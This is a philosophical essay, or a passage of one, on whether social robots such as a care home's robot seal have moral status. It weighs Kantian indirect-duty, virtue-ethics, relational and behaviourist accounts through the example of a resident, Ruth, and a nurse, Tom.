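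People seem to be sorting robots in a similar way. The RSPCA's *Do we love robots more than animals?* mentions owners who want the same robot vacuum back from the repair shop, and compares this with our long history of treating some animals as companions and others as tools. In Ruth's care home, the seal might be like a pet and the dishwasher like an ox.

The blogger notes that membership of a community is a social fact, whereas the seventh principle depends on an individual's point of view. If the seal had a name that everyone used, a place in the lounge and residents who asked after it, Tom couldn't deny that it had a role in the home just because he thought it was silly. Nor could Ruth make it a member by herself if no one else took any notice of it.

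But having a role may not be enough. Warren says that members have a *stronger* status than their intrinsic properties alone would give them. A pet parrot already has some status because it is alive and can feel, and its place in the family adds to this. The seal has no such status for its place in the home to strengthen. Warren explicitly allows people to include things that aren't alive, such as habitats, in her fifth principle, but she doesn't mention them in her sixth, so she may have had only living members in mind.

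Midgley's reasons for including animals also count against including the seal. She thought that people could tame animals because the animals could form bonds with them and learn to understand their social signals. Paro responds to touch, but it doesn't form a bond with Ruth or understand what she wants. Someone could drop this requirement and say that a robot belongs if people give it a place among them, but that would be a different account of a mixed community.

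*Rights for Robots* describes a proposal by Søraker that doesn't depend on a community. He thinks that an entity gains moral status if it is an irreplaceable part of a whole that it forms with a person, and if it helps to make that whole what it is. Ruth's seal might meet both conditions if she would refuse to exchange it for an identical copy and if looking after it had become part of who she was.

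## The view that ill-treating a robot corrupts the person who does it

Another argument is that Tom harms himself when he kicks the seal. It is much older than the arguments from attachment and from respect for people's judgements, which both start with Ruth. It comes from Immanuel Kant, who discussed a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn a living for him. Kant thought that only rational beings have moral status, so the man breaks no duty to the dog. But in Kant's view he damages "the kindly and humane qualities in himself", which he needs in his dealings with people.

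*The Virtuous Servant Owner* (Navon, 2021) also quotes Kant's argument that cruelty to animals dulls a person's shared feeling of their suffering, and so gradually uproots a natural disposition that is very useful to morality. Kant calls the duty to avoid such cruelty a duty to oneself. He thinks people even have a duty to themselves not to wantonly destroy beautiful things in inanimate nature, though cruelty to animals is much worse. A robot seal is inanimate, but Navon places social robots closer to animals because people respond to both in much the same way.

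If Tom has a duty of this kind about the seal, he owes it to himself or to people in general, so he wouldn't be released from it if Ruth grew tired of the seal or the manager let the staff throw it away. The duty would also apply in the storeroom at night, where Ruth's attachment gives him only a weak reason to stop.

### Flattery's version for robots that feel nothing

Several writers have adapted Kant's argument to robots. Tobias Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets it out roughly as follows:

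1. People who regularly treat sentient-like robots badly become more likely to treat other people badly.
2. People ought to avoid whatever makes them more likely to treat others badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

A sentient-like robot, such as the seal, looks and behaves as if it could feel. Treating it badly means doing something to it that would be wrong if it had moral status. Unlike Kant, Flattery thinks moral status comes from sentience, and he assumes for the sake of argument that robots aren't sentient.

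The view combines an empirical claim, that people who treat robots badly come to treat other people worse, with a moral claim, that people ought to avoid whatever makes them treat others worse. Flattery assumes the moral claim without argument. He means that it gives people a reason, which other reasons can outweigh. A stronger version would be hard to defend, since heavy drinking and stressful jobs such as policing may also make people treat each other worse, and few of us would ban them all.

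The claim about spread depends on more specific empirical claims. When a robot yelps or flinches, many people have a moral reaction, such as pity or a reluctance to go on. If they regularly suppress this reaction, it weakens. The same reaction helps to stop them hurting people, so they then treat people worse. This argument concerns repeated behaviour, so it gives little reason to think that throwing the seal at a wall just once would corrupt Tom.

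One objection is that dogs can suffer and robots can't. Flattery replies that Kant based the duty on the dog's resemblance to a person, not on its suffering. A dog in pain looks and sounds enough like a person in pain to engage the same habits, and a robot can do that without feeling anything.

Sweeney has a better objection. We believe that a dog yelps because it is in pain and that a robot doesn't, so someone who gets used to hitting robots may not get used to hitting things he believes can feel.

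Flattery answers that moral reactions aren't very sensitive to such beliefs. In two studies that Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2007, people were more reluctant to strike robots or switch them off when the robots simulated intelligence and emotion. In a 2009 study by Riek and colleagues, people who watched videos of robots being mistreated showed more empathy for the human-like ones. After somebody dismembered hitchBOT, a rudimentary hitchhiking robot, many people expressed moral feeling on social media, though presumably few thought the robot had suffered.

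This is good evidence that people can pity a robot without believing that it feels. But it doesn't show that suppressing this pity weakens it, or that pity for people would weaken too. A surgeon has to stop flinching when she cuts into a patient, and we don't expect her to become more violent at home. She has learned that flinching is out of place in the operating theatre. Someone who works with robots might similarly learn that pity is out of place in that work.

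Flattery also considers an objection drawn from earlier work by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, that hitting a robot makes someone more likely to hit people only if it represents hitting a person. The corruption argument would then not apply to Tom, because the seal represents nothing to him. Flattery replies that people react morally to robots even when they don't seem to be representing a living victim, so either the principle is false or they are representing one unconsciously. In the second case, hitting a robot could still make them more likely to hit people. But people could react morally to a robot without representing a victim and still not become more violent, so these reactions don't refute the principle.

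### The evidence that bad treatment spreads

There is little direct evidence that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly, and in 2023 Flattery knew of no study showing it. A good test might be to randomly assign people to handle a lifelike robot either roughly or gently for several months, then compare how the two groups treat people. The studies of pity and reluctance measure reactions that come much earlier in the supposed process.

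People on both sides therefore argue from other cases, especially violent video games. Flattery cites a 2020 American Psychological Association resolution linking violent games to more aggressive behaviour and less empathy. Other studies have found no such link, and no study has established that the games cause serious violence. Flattery points out that no ethics board would let researchers give people weapons after months of gaming and wait to see whether they attacked anyone. That is a fair explanation for the missing evidence, but it leaves open whether the games cause serious violence.

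He thinks violence towards animals is a closer comparison, because animals and robots are both physically present. Research supports a link between violence towards animals and violence towards people, but it hasn't established that one causes the other. Some people may do both because they already lack empathy. Flattery replies that hurting animals could still entrench that lack of empathy. But people who hurt animals usually believe that the animals feel it. If that belief helps to harden them, we can learn little from the research about people who kick robots. We can use it as evidence about robots only if we have already rejected Sweeney's objection.

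The claim that ill-treatment spreads from robots to people is plausible but unproven, and it may be true of only some people. Flattery thinks that even if it is true, its supporters have a reason to prevent the problem before protecting any robots. Nobody has to build robots that seem sentient, and building fewer would reduce the risk to people more effectively than building many and giving them rights. It would also avoid a contentious change in the law. He concludes that, other things being equal, designers should minimise the appearance of sentience in robots that people will deal with.

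Showing users the circuits wouldn't be enough, because people may react to a whimper even while they are looking at the wiring. But designers needn't prevent every kind of attachment. Flattery notes that people have kept robot vacuum cleaners, and even rocks, as pets. He distinguishes this choice from an involuntary reaction to something that seems to feel, and only the reaction worries him. He also allows that a robot's benefits, for example in healthcare, may outweigh the risk, so his principle doesn't rule out a therapeutic robot seal.

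### What the act shows about the person

Sparrow (2020) argues in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* that treating a robot cruelly can be vicious even if it never affects how the person treats anyone else. He draws on virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. He doesn't want to rely on the claim that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people. In his view, researchers have split into two camps over whether fantasies influence behaviour, each convinced it is right, and an argument that depends on the answer will persuade only people who already agree.

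In one of Sparrow's examples, a man buys a very realistic robot dog that cowers and cries out. He flies into a rage and beats it to pieces with a baseball bat. In another, a man owns a white robot butler and a black one. He is polite to the white one but swears at the black one and beats it. Many people will think the second man is a racist, without having to predict how he will treat his neighbours. This is because, according to Sparrow, vices consist partly of characteristic thoughts, emotions and fantasies. Only a cruel person, he says, "would take pleasure in 'torturing' a robot".

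Sparrow doesn't think kindness to a robot is a virtue in the way that cruelty to one is a vice. He sees nothing to admire in someone who pats a robot dog every day and gives it treats. He compares this with how we judge failed attempts. We think attempted murder is nearly as bad as murder, even when the would-be murderer is hopelessly incompetent. But we admire a hopeless attempt to help much less than a successful one, because virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes understanding how the world works. Since a robot can't benefit from kindness, he thinks being kind to it is morally neutral at best.

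If that is right, Ruth earns no moral credit for keeping the seal warm, and Tom shows no lack of virtue by not joining in. This seems a little hard on Ruth, but she knows the seal gets nothing out of the blanket. She is playing rather than trying to help it, and people don't usually need moral credit for playing.

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, rejects the asymmetry. According to *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), he argues that vice also takes practical wisdom, since someone who wants to harm a robot has to know where it is vulnerable. But a vandal can know where to hit something without knowing what is worth doing, so this seems to be a different kind of knowledge from the kind Sparrow has in mind.

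Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, combine the two versions. They say that abusing a robot both reveals a defect in someone's character and strengthens it, and that it sets a bad example. They are particularly worried about obedience. A social robot seems to recognise its user as a person, does whatever he wants and never judges him. He may come to enjoy having complete power over something that seems like a companion, and start to expect the same obedience from people. They acknowledge that the evidence for this is sparse. The worry also fits a robot butler better than a robot seal, which doesn't take orders.

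Cappuccio and colleagues allow for exceptions. They describe a worker who gets used to seeing robots as machines because his job is to dismantle old ones, or to kick new ones to see whether they stay upright. They don't blame him, because he has never had a social relationship with the robots and his job requires him not to form one.

They contrast him with a child whose parents can no longer afford to maintain her robot dog. They think the parents should part her from it carefully, perhaps even with a funeral, because she has developed a real capacity for compassion and the parents shouldn't force her to suppress it. This gives other people a reason to respect what someone imagines, beyond sparing that person grief. The reason probably applies less to Ruth, whose character was settled long before she met the seal.

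### Telling real company from simulated company

If Tom can see that the seal feels nothing, it isn't obvious why a good person in his position would treat it as if it did. Miyahara and Shimizu, in *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, apply this thought to chatbots. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. LaMDA had produced text asking Google to consider its well-being. A compassionate manager would listen if an employee made that request. But Miyahara and Shimizu think that someone who responded the same way to a chatbot, merely because it used the same words, would be taking compassion too far. She would lack the practical wisdom to tell real social partners from simulated ones.

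They say this wisdom involves two skills: stepping back from an immediate impression that somebody is there, and noticing what led up to a remark. LaMDA produced the sentence about having feelings after Lemoine had asked whether it had any. When someone asked another language model, GPT-3, what being a squirrel was like, it produced the answer that being a squirrel was very exciting, and nobody concluded that it was a squirrel.

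We can extend Miyahara and Shimizu's argument to the seal, although they aren't discussing people who kick robots. When the seal cries out, Tom can step back and remember that its designers made it respond to handling. He isn't being callous if he carries on wiping it down. Ruth has this kind of wisdom too, since she can tell a robot from an animal and still plays with the robot.

Cappuccio and colleagues had already answered a similar objection. They argue that practical wisdom isn't a calculation that people make separately from their feelings. Moral habits form largely without deliberate control, so a person who knows that a robot feels nothing may still get into bad habits with it. Miyahara and Shimizu doubt that habits carry over from chatbots to people, because the conversations are so different. The disagreement is partly about whether habits respond to a difference that the person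 already understands. This is another version of the empirical question that the virtue argument was supposed to avoid.

Sparrow's version avoids this problem because he is concerned with what someone enjoys. A person can be very good at telling robots from animals and still enjoy pretending to torture an animal.

### Tom, who imagines nothing

Suppose Tom finds the seal in the middle of the corridor and kicks it aside as he would a cardboard box. He doesn't imagine that it is hurt, and he gets no pleasure from kicking it. Sparrow's argument gives us no reason to call this cruel. Tom is much like the worker who tests prototypes, although he has less excuse because nobody asked him to kick the seal. He may be careless, and if he knows what the seal means to Ruth, he is being inconsiderate to her.

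Flattery's argument applies to Tom only if he feels something when the seal cries out. If he feels nothing, he has no reaction that repeated kicking could weaken. But people can wince at something without imagining anything about it. If Tom winces every time and makes himself carry on, the argument applies to him even though he is certain that the seal is an appliance.

Under this argument, the people who feel least have the weakest obligation to treat robots gently. This may seem strange, but if Tom would also feel nothing when a real animal cried out, something was already wrong with him, and being gentle with a robot might not fix it.

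Suppose that Neil, a night porter, takes the seal into the storeroom and kicks it because he enjoys imagining that it is in agony. He may do less damage than Tom did in the corridor, but Sparrow would still say that Neil is the cruel one, and most people would probably agree. Neil is cruel because of what he himself imagines, so his behaviour would be just as cruel if Ruth had never moved into the home.

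Sparrow goes further, saying it is unethical to enjoy representations of unethical behaviour. Taken literally, this would condemn a theatre audience that enjoys watching Richard III plot his murders. But the audience may be enjoying his wit and nerve, whereas Neil enjoys the pain. Elsie's grandson, who wants to hunt the seal with a walking stick, probably enjoys the chase. Some people seem to enjoy the pain in gory films but are otherwise gentle, so even Neil's pleasure may be weaker evidence about his character than Sparrow thinks.

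Ruth's imagining could affect Tom's duties indirectly. After hearing her call the seal "he" every morning for two years, he might begin to see it a little as she does. To kick it, he would then have to suppress a reaction he wouldn't have had without her. If Flattery is right, this would give him a reason not to kick the seal, though he wouldn't owe that to Ruth. A plumber who had never met her might have no such reason.

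Tom could perhaps avoid this by training himself to see only motors and fur. Cappuccio and colleagues warn that this could do harm, because people use the same tendency to see minds in things when they try to understand each other. They would not want him to dull it in general. But they don't show that seeing one robot as a machine would dull it, and Tom seems to have seen the robot this way so far without becoming a worse nurse.

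### How other people would see him

Coeckelbergh's character condition could apply to Tom even if he feels nothing, because it depends on whether other people would *see* him as a bad person or a danger to humans. Coeckelbergh chose this wording deliberately, because he thinks what counts as virtuous depends on other people's assessment as well as one's own.

The 2026 experiment on Sparrow's asymmetry tests whether observers more readily condemn vice towards robots than praise virtue towards them, when judging a person's character and whether the person's action was permissible. For Sparrow, these judgements can show only how many people share his intuitions, and he could still think the rest are mistaken. On Coeckelbergh's condition, they help determine whether the robot has standing.

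This makes a great deal depend on who is watching. The residents might think Tom was a brute while the other nurses thought nothing of it, and we can't tell from the condition whose opinion counts. Observers can also misunderstand what they see. Someone who thought the engineers were cruel to kick Spot, the robot dog, could reasonably change his mind about them once he learned why they did it, even if he still disliked watching the video.

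A mistaken impression can still give Tom a reason to be careful. Suppose a resident who relies on him to lift her out of bed sees him kick the seal and hears it squeal. She can't tell whether he is cruel or just thinks of it as a box, and she has good reason to be frightened. Tom owes it to her not to frighten her, whatever his character. But if he kicks the seal only in the storeroom, he frightens nobody. Coeckelbergh's condition would then count against him only if it matters what people *would* think of him if they saw him, even when they would be wrong.

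## The view that relations can make a robot a moral patient

In the arguments about attachment and character, Tom has to be careful with the seal because of something about Ruth or himself. Mark Coeckelbergh, who has also written on indirect standing, shares a more radical view with David Gunkel, a philosopher at Northern Illinois University. They think a thing's moral status comes from its relations with others, not from what it is like inside. *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, 2025) sets out this view and answers some of its critics. If they are right, Tom couldn't find out what he owes the seal by examining its wiring.

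### Starting from the relation

On the property view, we decide which property gives moral status, then check whether a thing has it. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, doubts that we can do either with certainty. Philosophers who defend animals disagree about which property matters. Singer chooses the capacity to suffer, while Regan chooses being the "subject of a life", and we have no "Book of Values" in which to look up the answer. We also can't observe properties of this kind directly, because we see how a thing behaves and not what it experiences.

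These doubts are reasonable, but we rarely need certainty before we act. A vet who sees a dog limp gives it a painkiller without first proving that it can feel pain. Coeckelbergh himself later rejects the demand for absolute certainty, which he traces to Descartes. He also sees that someone could raise the same doubts about relations, since it isn't obvious which ones matter or how we would know.

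He also complains that the property view can't make sense of people like Ruth. On that view, he says, all we can do is dismiss their behaviour as childish or ignorant and ask, "Don't you know this is a machine?" But make-believe isn't a mistake, so a property theorist needn't think Ruth is confused.

The positive part of the view begins with language and social life. Suppose the home's inventory lists the seal as equipment, while Ruth calls it "he". Tom has heard both before he has thought about what the seal is. Coeckelbergh argues that such habits of speech, along with a culture's technology and religion, shape how a robot appears to us. He borrows Wittgenstein's phrase "form of life" for this background. In a nursing home, for example, other people may encourage a resident's relation with a robot or condemn it. Coeckelbergh thinks even people who call a robot a "machine" have already taken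 a moral stance. *Towards a social-relational approach*, an early statement of the view, argues that people's identity also depends on their relations, so someone who lives with an intelligent robot doesn't remain the same individual.

Gunkel puts more weight on the encounter itself. He draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that ethics starts when someone confronts me and I have to respond, before I have worked out what kind of being it is. Levinas wrote of the "face" of the other, which he reserved for humans, but Gunkel wants to leave open whether an animal or a robot could have one too. An encounter is always with a particular individual. Coeckelbergh mentions a book in which Jacques Derrida describes his cat looking at him and insists that he means a real cat, not a symbol for all cats. We could pay the same attention to one robot in one home, instead of asking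 about robots in general.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh conclude that we already treat some beings as mattering, and afterwards "find" properties in them that justify this treatment. In their view, the property view reverses this order by assuming that we first discover that a being has the right properties and then start to respect it. A family that names its dog and lets it sleep on the sofa will readily talk about the dog's feelings, while people who run an industrial farm define their pigs as raw material and have little reason to ask about the pigs' feelings.

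Proponents of this view start from the relation between person and robot. Coeckelbergh writes that if an elderly person is very attached to her Paro and regards it as a pet or a baby, we should discuss that relation rather than the robot's moral standing. He doesn't claim that robots are "others" in Levinas's sense. In 2013 he doubted that relations with robots could become ethical relations of that kind, but he thought there might be room for moral experiences somewhere between a mere machine and an "other".

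### What relations might do

Writers who defend the relational view often make three claims together, which need different support:

1. *Relations explain ascriptions.* People come to treat something as a moral patient because of how they talk about it, meet it and live with it.
2. *Relations are evidence.* People who stand in a close relation to something are in a good position to know whether it is a moral patient.
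3. *Relations constitute status.* Something is a moral patient because of the relations it stands in, and wouldn't be one without them.

The claim about explanation is the easiest to accept, because people do come to care about things through names, stories and company. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would like more research on how people decide who counts morally, and they mention a 2021 study by Lima and colleagues that used AI-generated art to investigate the moral standing of AI. Such studies could show whether contact with a machine, or with its products, changes people's opinion of it, but not whether the new opinion is right. A property theorist can therefore accept all their findings, just as we can explain why a child believes in Father Christmas without concluding that he exists.

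The claim about evidence also has some merit. Coeckelbergh points out that people who live with a robot have "tacit" knowledge of it, which they may not be able to put into words, and he asks why philosophers don't talk to them. A farmer who has milked the same cow for years may notice that she is in pain when a visitor sees nothing wrong. But the farmer has noticed the cow's pain, and a property theorist can easily explain why pain matters. Ruth's two years with the seal have taught her how it responds to stroking, but she would readily agree that they haven't given her evidence that it feels anything.

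Only the claim that relations constitute status conflicts with the property view, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh seem to make that claim. They say that an AI's moral status is a "socially constructed recognition" that emerges from its relationships, rather than something inherent in it because of its capabilities. If that is true, Ruth's imagining might help to make the seal a moral patient, even if no one learns anything new about the seal.

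### Can people confer the capacity to be wronged?

People create some statuses by accepting them, as they do with banknotes. The American philosopher John Searle described this with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper, for example, counts as a twenty-dollar bill in the United States. A knife cuts because of its shape and hardness, but the paper's physical structure doesn't make it money. Once people accept the status, it brings real rights and obligations, so someone who owes twenty dollars can settle the debt by handing over the bill. The status doesn't depend on any one person's opinion, and a man who thinks his twenty-dollar bill is worthless is wrong.

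Coeckelbergh has applied this idea to moral status. As Gunkel and Coeckelbergh describe his proposal, we help to create moral status by declaring that something has it, and we maintain it by what we continue to say, rather than just recognising it in the world.

Citizenship may be a closer comparison than money, because people have already given it to robots. In October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a human-like face. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, discusses the controversy that followed and notes that people in Japan had earlier recognised a non-legal kind of citizenship for robots such as Paro. If Ruth's seal had this status, it would count as a citizen among people who accepted the arrangement. Would Tom then be able to wrong it?

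The best argument for this view is that new statuses create new ways of wronging someone. Nobody could cheat a woman of her vote before there were elections, or break a marriage vow to her before there was marriage. If accepting a status can create these wrongs, perhaps it can create a moral patient too. We also talk about wronging things that feel nothing, as when a dishonest clerk cheats a company. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that environmental ethicists have long had to manage without the usual properties, because consciousness and rationality don't seem to apply to mountains, rivers and forests. A defender of conferred status can add that the property view depends on acceptance as well. If somebody asks why suffering makes a being count, we may have to reply that we just accept that it does.

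One objection is that the voter and the wife were already moral patients, since things could go well or badly for them before anyone gave them a further claim. When the clerk cheats the company, its owners, workers and customers lose by it. If nobody could lose anything, it is hard to see who would have a complaint. Sophia could receive a passport, but a robot that feels nothing would not benefit from it. Perhaps we can't prove that suffering matters, but it doesn't follow that it matters because we accept that it does. We can't prove the basic rules of logic without using them, yet few people conclude that those rules hold by agreement.

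Statuses that depend on acceptance also disappear when people stop accepting them. If everyone gave up the dollar, the notes would no longer be money, and nobody would be mistaken about the paper. But if everyone stopped treating dogs as moral patients, a kick would still hurt a dog as much as before. Most of us would say that people had started to wrong dogs on a huge scale, not that dogs could no longer be wronged.

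A relationist could weaken her view and say that either suffering or acceptance is enough to make something a moral patient. This would protect the dogs whatever people thought of them. But she would still have to explain how wronging the seal differs from breaking a rule that other people have made about it. Wronging a dog differs because of what happens to the dog, but it is hard to find a difference in the seal's case, so the comparison with money seems to support only indirect standing.

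*Is moral status done with words?* (2024) objects to the idea that people confer moral status by declaring it. An official can marry a couple by pronouncing them married because a convention gives her the authority. Moral discussion has no such convention, so someone who declares that robots have moral status will probably fail to give it to them. If a whole society gradually comes to accept that robots have moral status, we don't need declarations to explain the change. The paper proposes that people who say robots have moral status are making assertions. This is surely closer to what Ruth and Tom would be doing if they disagreed about the seal. If they were making declarations, they would be like two umpires giving opposite rulings, and neither would have any reason to listen to the other's arguments.

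Even if acceptance could create a moral patient, Ruth couldn't do it by herself. If she decided her buttons were money, no shop would have to take them. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh agree that within a society moral status isn't a matter of what individuals "believe, think, or want". Imagining is also different from accepting. Children who play shop with toy banknotes know the notes buy nothing outside the game.

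An encounter with a face doesn't need a whole society, so perhaps the seal could confront Ruth alone. But then only Ruth would have to respond. Tom has also looked at the seal, and nothing in it confronted him. If he has missed something that is really there, Ruth's imagining didn't put it there.

### Relativism and the beings nobody relates to

Critics of the relational view, such as Vincent Müller, worry that without fixed criteria people could judge the same thing differently in different places, with no way to tell who was right. For example, a robot seal might be a moral patient in Ruth's home but a mere thing in the house across the road.

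Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that this doesn't make every claim about moral status acceptable. Once a community has established something's moral status, it is a social fact that individuals can't wish away, and only some statements about moral status will make sense in that community's language. They favour what Charles Ess calls "ethical pluralism", in which people share norms but interpret and apply them differently in different cultures. They also quote Robert Scott, who thought a relativist society could still have standards, because people can establish them together and keep renewing them.

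This is a good answer to the worry that any individual could make up the rules, but it doesn't help if a whole community agrees on something terrible. Köhler points out that slave owners may harden themselves to the plight of the people they enslave. If people's actual responses determined moral status, the enslaved would have none, at least relative to the owners. The stability of social facts makes this worse, since a society can exclude people for centuries.

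Relationists can fairly say that people have often used properties to justify such exclusions. Slave owners, for instance, claimed that enslaved people lacked reason. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh hope that paying attention to relations will help us notice who has the power to decide who counts. But the owners' claim was false, and their opponents could say so. An opponent who thought moral status was only what a community had established could have said that enslaved people's status ought to change, but not that the community was mistaken about who could be wronged.

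Similar trouble arises with a being to whom nobody relates, such as a stray dog or an old man who has outlived his family and whom no one remembers. A relationist can reply that a walker who finds the dog in a ditch is already in a relation with it and has to respond. Coeckelbergh also counts natural relations, such as an animal's place in an ecosystem, so almost nothing is without relations. But suppose the walker feels nothing and goes home. He has done nothing wrong if his response determines the dog's status. If he ought to have responded differently, the reason is presumably something about the dog, most obviously its pain.

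Several critics think the relational view still depends on properties. Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that it is the property view in disguise, because how we relate to things depends on their properties. Sven Nyholm accepts that we don't usually work out how we should treat someone by first identifying their mental properties, but he thinks those properties still help determine which treatment is appropriate.

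Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never wanted to get rid of properties, only to change their role. They think properties matter as they appear to us within a relation. Borrowing from Kant, they add that we never have access to a thing as it is in itself, so whatever we say about its inner nature is something we project onto it afterwards. In their view, it is the property theorists who are relationists without acknowledging it.

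If we projected all moral status onto others, it would be hard to explain how we find out that we were wrong about someone. Suppose nurses treat an unresponsive patient as if he weren't there, and a brain scan then shows that he is aware of them. They will start talking to him and regret not having done so earlier. They won't think that the scan, or the change in how they treat him, gave him a status he lacked before. The relational view can explain why they ignored him more easily than why they should regret it.

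Relationists also hope to stop judging everything by human standards. Barrow (2022), in *Thinking unwise*, argues that Gunkel doesn't succeed, because he judges each case by how things seem from a human perspective. One could reply that everyone does this, even a biologist who decides that crabs feel pain, and that it doesn't make her biased in favour of humans. But if the biologist is right, the crab was in pain before anyone had a perspective on it, whereas Coeckelbergh openly accepts that moral status depends on human subjectivity and denies that moral standing is "out there" waiting for us to define it. So the objection has some force against the claim that relations constitute moral status, and much less against the claim that they explain how people ascribe it.

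Barrow also complains that a case-by-case approach gives too little guidance. Tom could read everything Gunkel has written and still not know whether he may shut the seal in the storeroom for the night. Telling him to respond responsibly doesn't help much if he is asking which response would be responsible. Coeckelbergh might not mind the lack of guidance, because he thinks philosophers should keep the discussion of moral standing open.

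### When designers build the appearance

In *Dangerous liaisons* (2025), Adrienne de Ruiter discusses philosophers who think that even human moral status comes from the practices through which people learn to respect and value one another. She argues that our ways of relating morally to others are often mistaken, and that social AI, including robots and chatbots, makes mistakes more likely. Its designers give it traits and forms of interaction that would be morally relevant in a person or an animal, so that people will respond to it morally. We therefore can't take the moral appearance of these interactions at face value, and we need some further ground for deciding in which relations we are right to ascribe moral status.

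This is a strong argument against treating a relation with a robot as evidence. Smoke is good evidence of fire, but not in a theatre with a smoke machine running. Similarly, Paro's cries are evidence of what its designers wanted people to feel.

The argument also raises a problem for anyone who thinks that relations constitute moral status. If people's responses to a robot made it a moral patient, they couldn't be mistaken in responding to it as one. A relationist might reply that social facts allow for fakes. A forged banknote isn't money even if every shop in the street accepts it, because the right authority didn't issue it, and perhaps a relation with a robot can be a forgery too. But to say so, we would need a rule about which relations are genuine, which is the further ground that de Ruiter asks for. If the rule is that the other party must be able to feel, we have returned to the property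 view. Coeckelbergh says that some ways of seeing an entity are better than others, and that we have to evaluate them in particular situations. That allows us to criticise a misleading appearance but doesn't explain what would make it misleading.

Ruth doesn't take the appearance at face value, so someone who argued that her relation with the seal made it a moral patient would be claiming more for the relation than she does.

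Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, find shortcomings in both the property-based and the relational standards, and base moral status on the continuity of relations instead. Continuity would at least distinguish Ruth's two years with the seal from a passing whim. But we don't think a man who has wound the same clock every night for fifty years could wrong it by forgetting.

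*Alignment Is Not Enough*, also from 2026, takes a more practical approach. It compares seven frameworks for governing AI and finds that they treat every encounter between a person and an AI system as the use of a tool. It proposes "relational impact assessments", with a sample assessment of a companion AI that people already use, and protocols for giving different degrees of moral consideration. It doesn't claim that current systems are conscious. If the home assessed the seal this way, it might ask what would happen to Ruth if the staff took the seal away. What people owe Ruth is enough to make that question well worth asking.

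### Danaher on performance

John Danaher also wants to avoid arguing about what goes on inside a robot, but he looks at how the robot behaves rather than how people relate to it. He proposes that similar behaviour should bring the same moral status, a view he calls "ethical behaviourism". So if a robot consistently behaves like a dog in pain, and we think dogs matter because they feel pain, we owe the robot what we owe the dog.

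Danaher allows that consciousness may be what ultimately gives something moral status. But we can't observe anyone else's experiences and always have to infer them from behaviour, so he thinks behaviour that would convince us about a person or an animal should be enough for a robot too. He applies this even to the philosopher's "zombie", an imaginary being that looks and acts just like a human but has no experiences. He says we should treat it as we treat any human, because nothing could confirm that the experiences were missing.

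He asks us to imagine someone who learns that her spouse of twenty years is a silicon-based alien from the Andromeda galaxy. The alien has always been loving and supportive, and still is. It would be remarkably cruel to decide that the alien no longer matters morally because of what it is made of.

The example is persuasive, but few of us would have any other explanation for twenty years of love and support, whereas we often have one for a robot's behaviour. Michael Hauskeller, whom Danaher quotes, argues that if we can explain a robot's behaviour by its programming, we have no good reason to think it expresses anything. Danaher replies that people also breed animals, and may one day design their children's genes, without lowering the moral status of either. This shows that a designed being can be a moral patient, but it doesn't quite answer Hauskeller. A breeder who wants a dog that whimpers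 when it is hurt relies on the dog's ability to feel pain, while an engineer can make a robot whimper without that ability.

Danaher allows that people can fake behaviour. If a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg, and the next day you see him running in the street, you have good reason to think he was pretending. That reason comes from seeing more of his behaviour, not from looking into his mind. Danaher thinks we should test robots in the same way, and that people who don't check whether a robot's behaviour is consistent may jump to conclusions about its moral status.

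The seal would do poorly on a test like this. It may squeal when Tom handles it roughly, but it doesn't look for food or crawl away from a cold window to a warm corner. Some future robot might do much better. In either case, Ruth's imagining makes no difference to the result, because anyone can observe the performance. The seal makes the same movements for Ruth and Elsie, although they imagine opposite things about it. If a robot passed the test, Tom would owe it as much as Ruth did, even if nobody had ever imagined anything about it.

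### Minimalism

Köhler calls attempts to say when to grant something moral status without taking sides in the philosophy of mind "minimalism". A minimalist must give a sufficient condition that we can check without knowing whether the thing has a mind, and that gives plausible answers in particular cases without relying on a theory of mind. He suggests that we can read both Danaher's view and the relational view as minimalist, and argues that neither meets both requirements.

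Danaher can avoid giving moral status to Köhler's creature that looks up its responses on a chip, because he counts the workings of the brain as behaviour, and the chip doesn't work like a brain. But then, Köhler says, he gives moral status to just those things that have minds according to functionalism, the theory that to have a mind is to have internal states that play the right causal roles. Other philosophers think that a mind needs an evolutionary history. They would say that Data, the android in *Star Trek*, has no mind, and would probably deny that he has the moral status of a human, however human his behaviour. So Danaher's view looks plausible only to people who already hold a suitable theory of mind.

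Danaher could reply that he is telling us what to do when we don't know which theory is true, and this seems fair. But he would also be admitting that minds matter, and that behaviour matters as a sign of them.

Köhler tests the relational view by comparing it with a theory of colour on which a thing is red if it looks red to suitable observers in suitable conditions. Similarly, a thing might be a moral patient if it arouses moral regard in suitable observers in suitable conditions. The analogy solves the problem about slave owners, because people who have hardened themselves to others' suffering aren't suitable observers.

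But it doesn't help robots. In the study of children and the robot Robovie, an adult ended each session by ordering Robovie into a closet, and Robovie protested that it was dark and lonely in there. Köhler thinks anyone in the child's position would probably feel for the robot. But a person in another room was controlling it, and he expects we would stop thinking Robovie mattered once we learned this. If so, suitable observers have to be people who aren't mistaken about whether something has a mind, and we need a view about minds to identify them.

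Köhler denies assuming that only things with minds can matter. People may feel a different kind of moral regard for a magnificent oak, and learning that the oak has no mind wouldn't change it. He thinks what people feel for robots is closely tied to seeing minds in them, so it is likely to fade when they learn that the robots have none. A determined relationist could say that our intuitions about such cases are a prejudice we should give up. Köhler replies that we would need a good reason to give them up, and that their conflict with minimalism isn't one.

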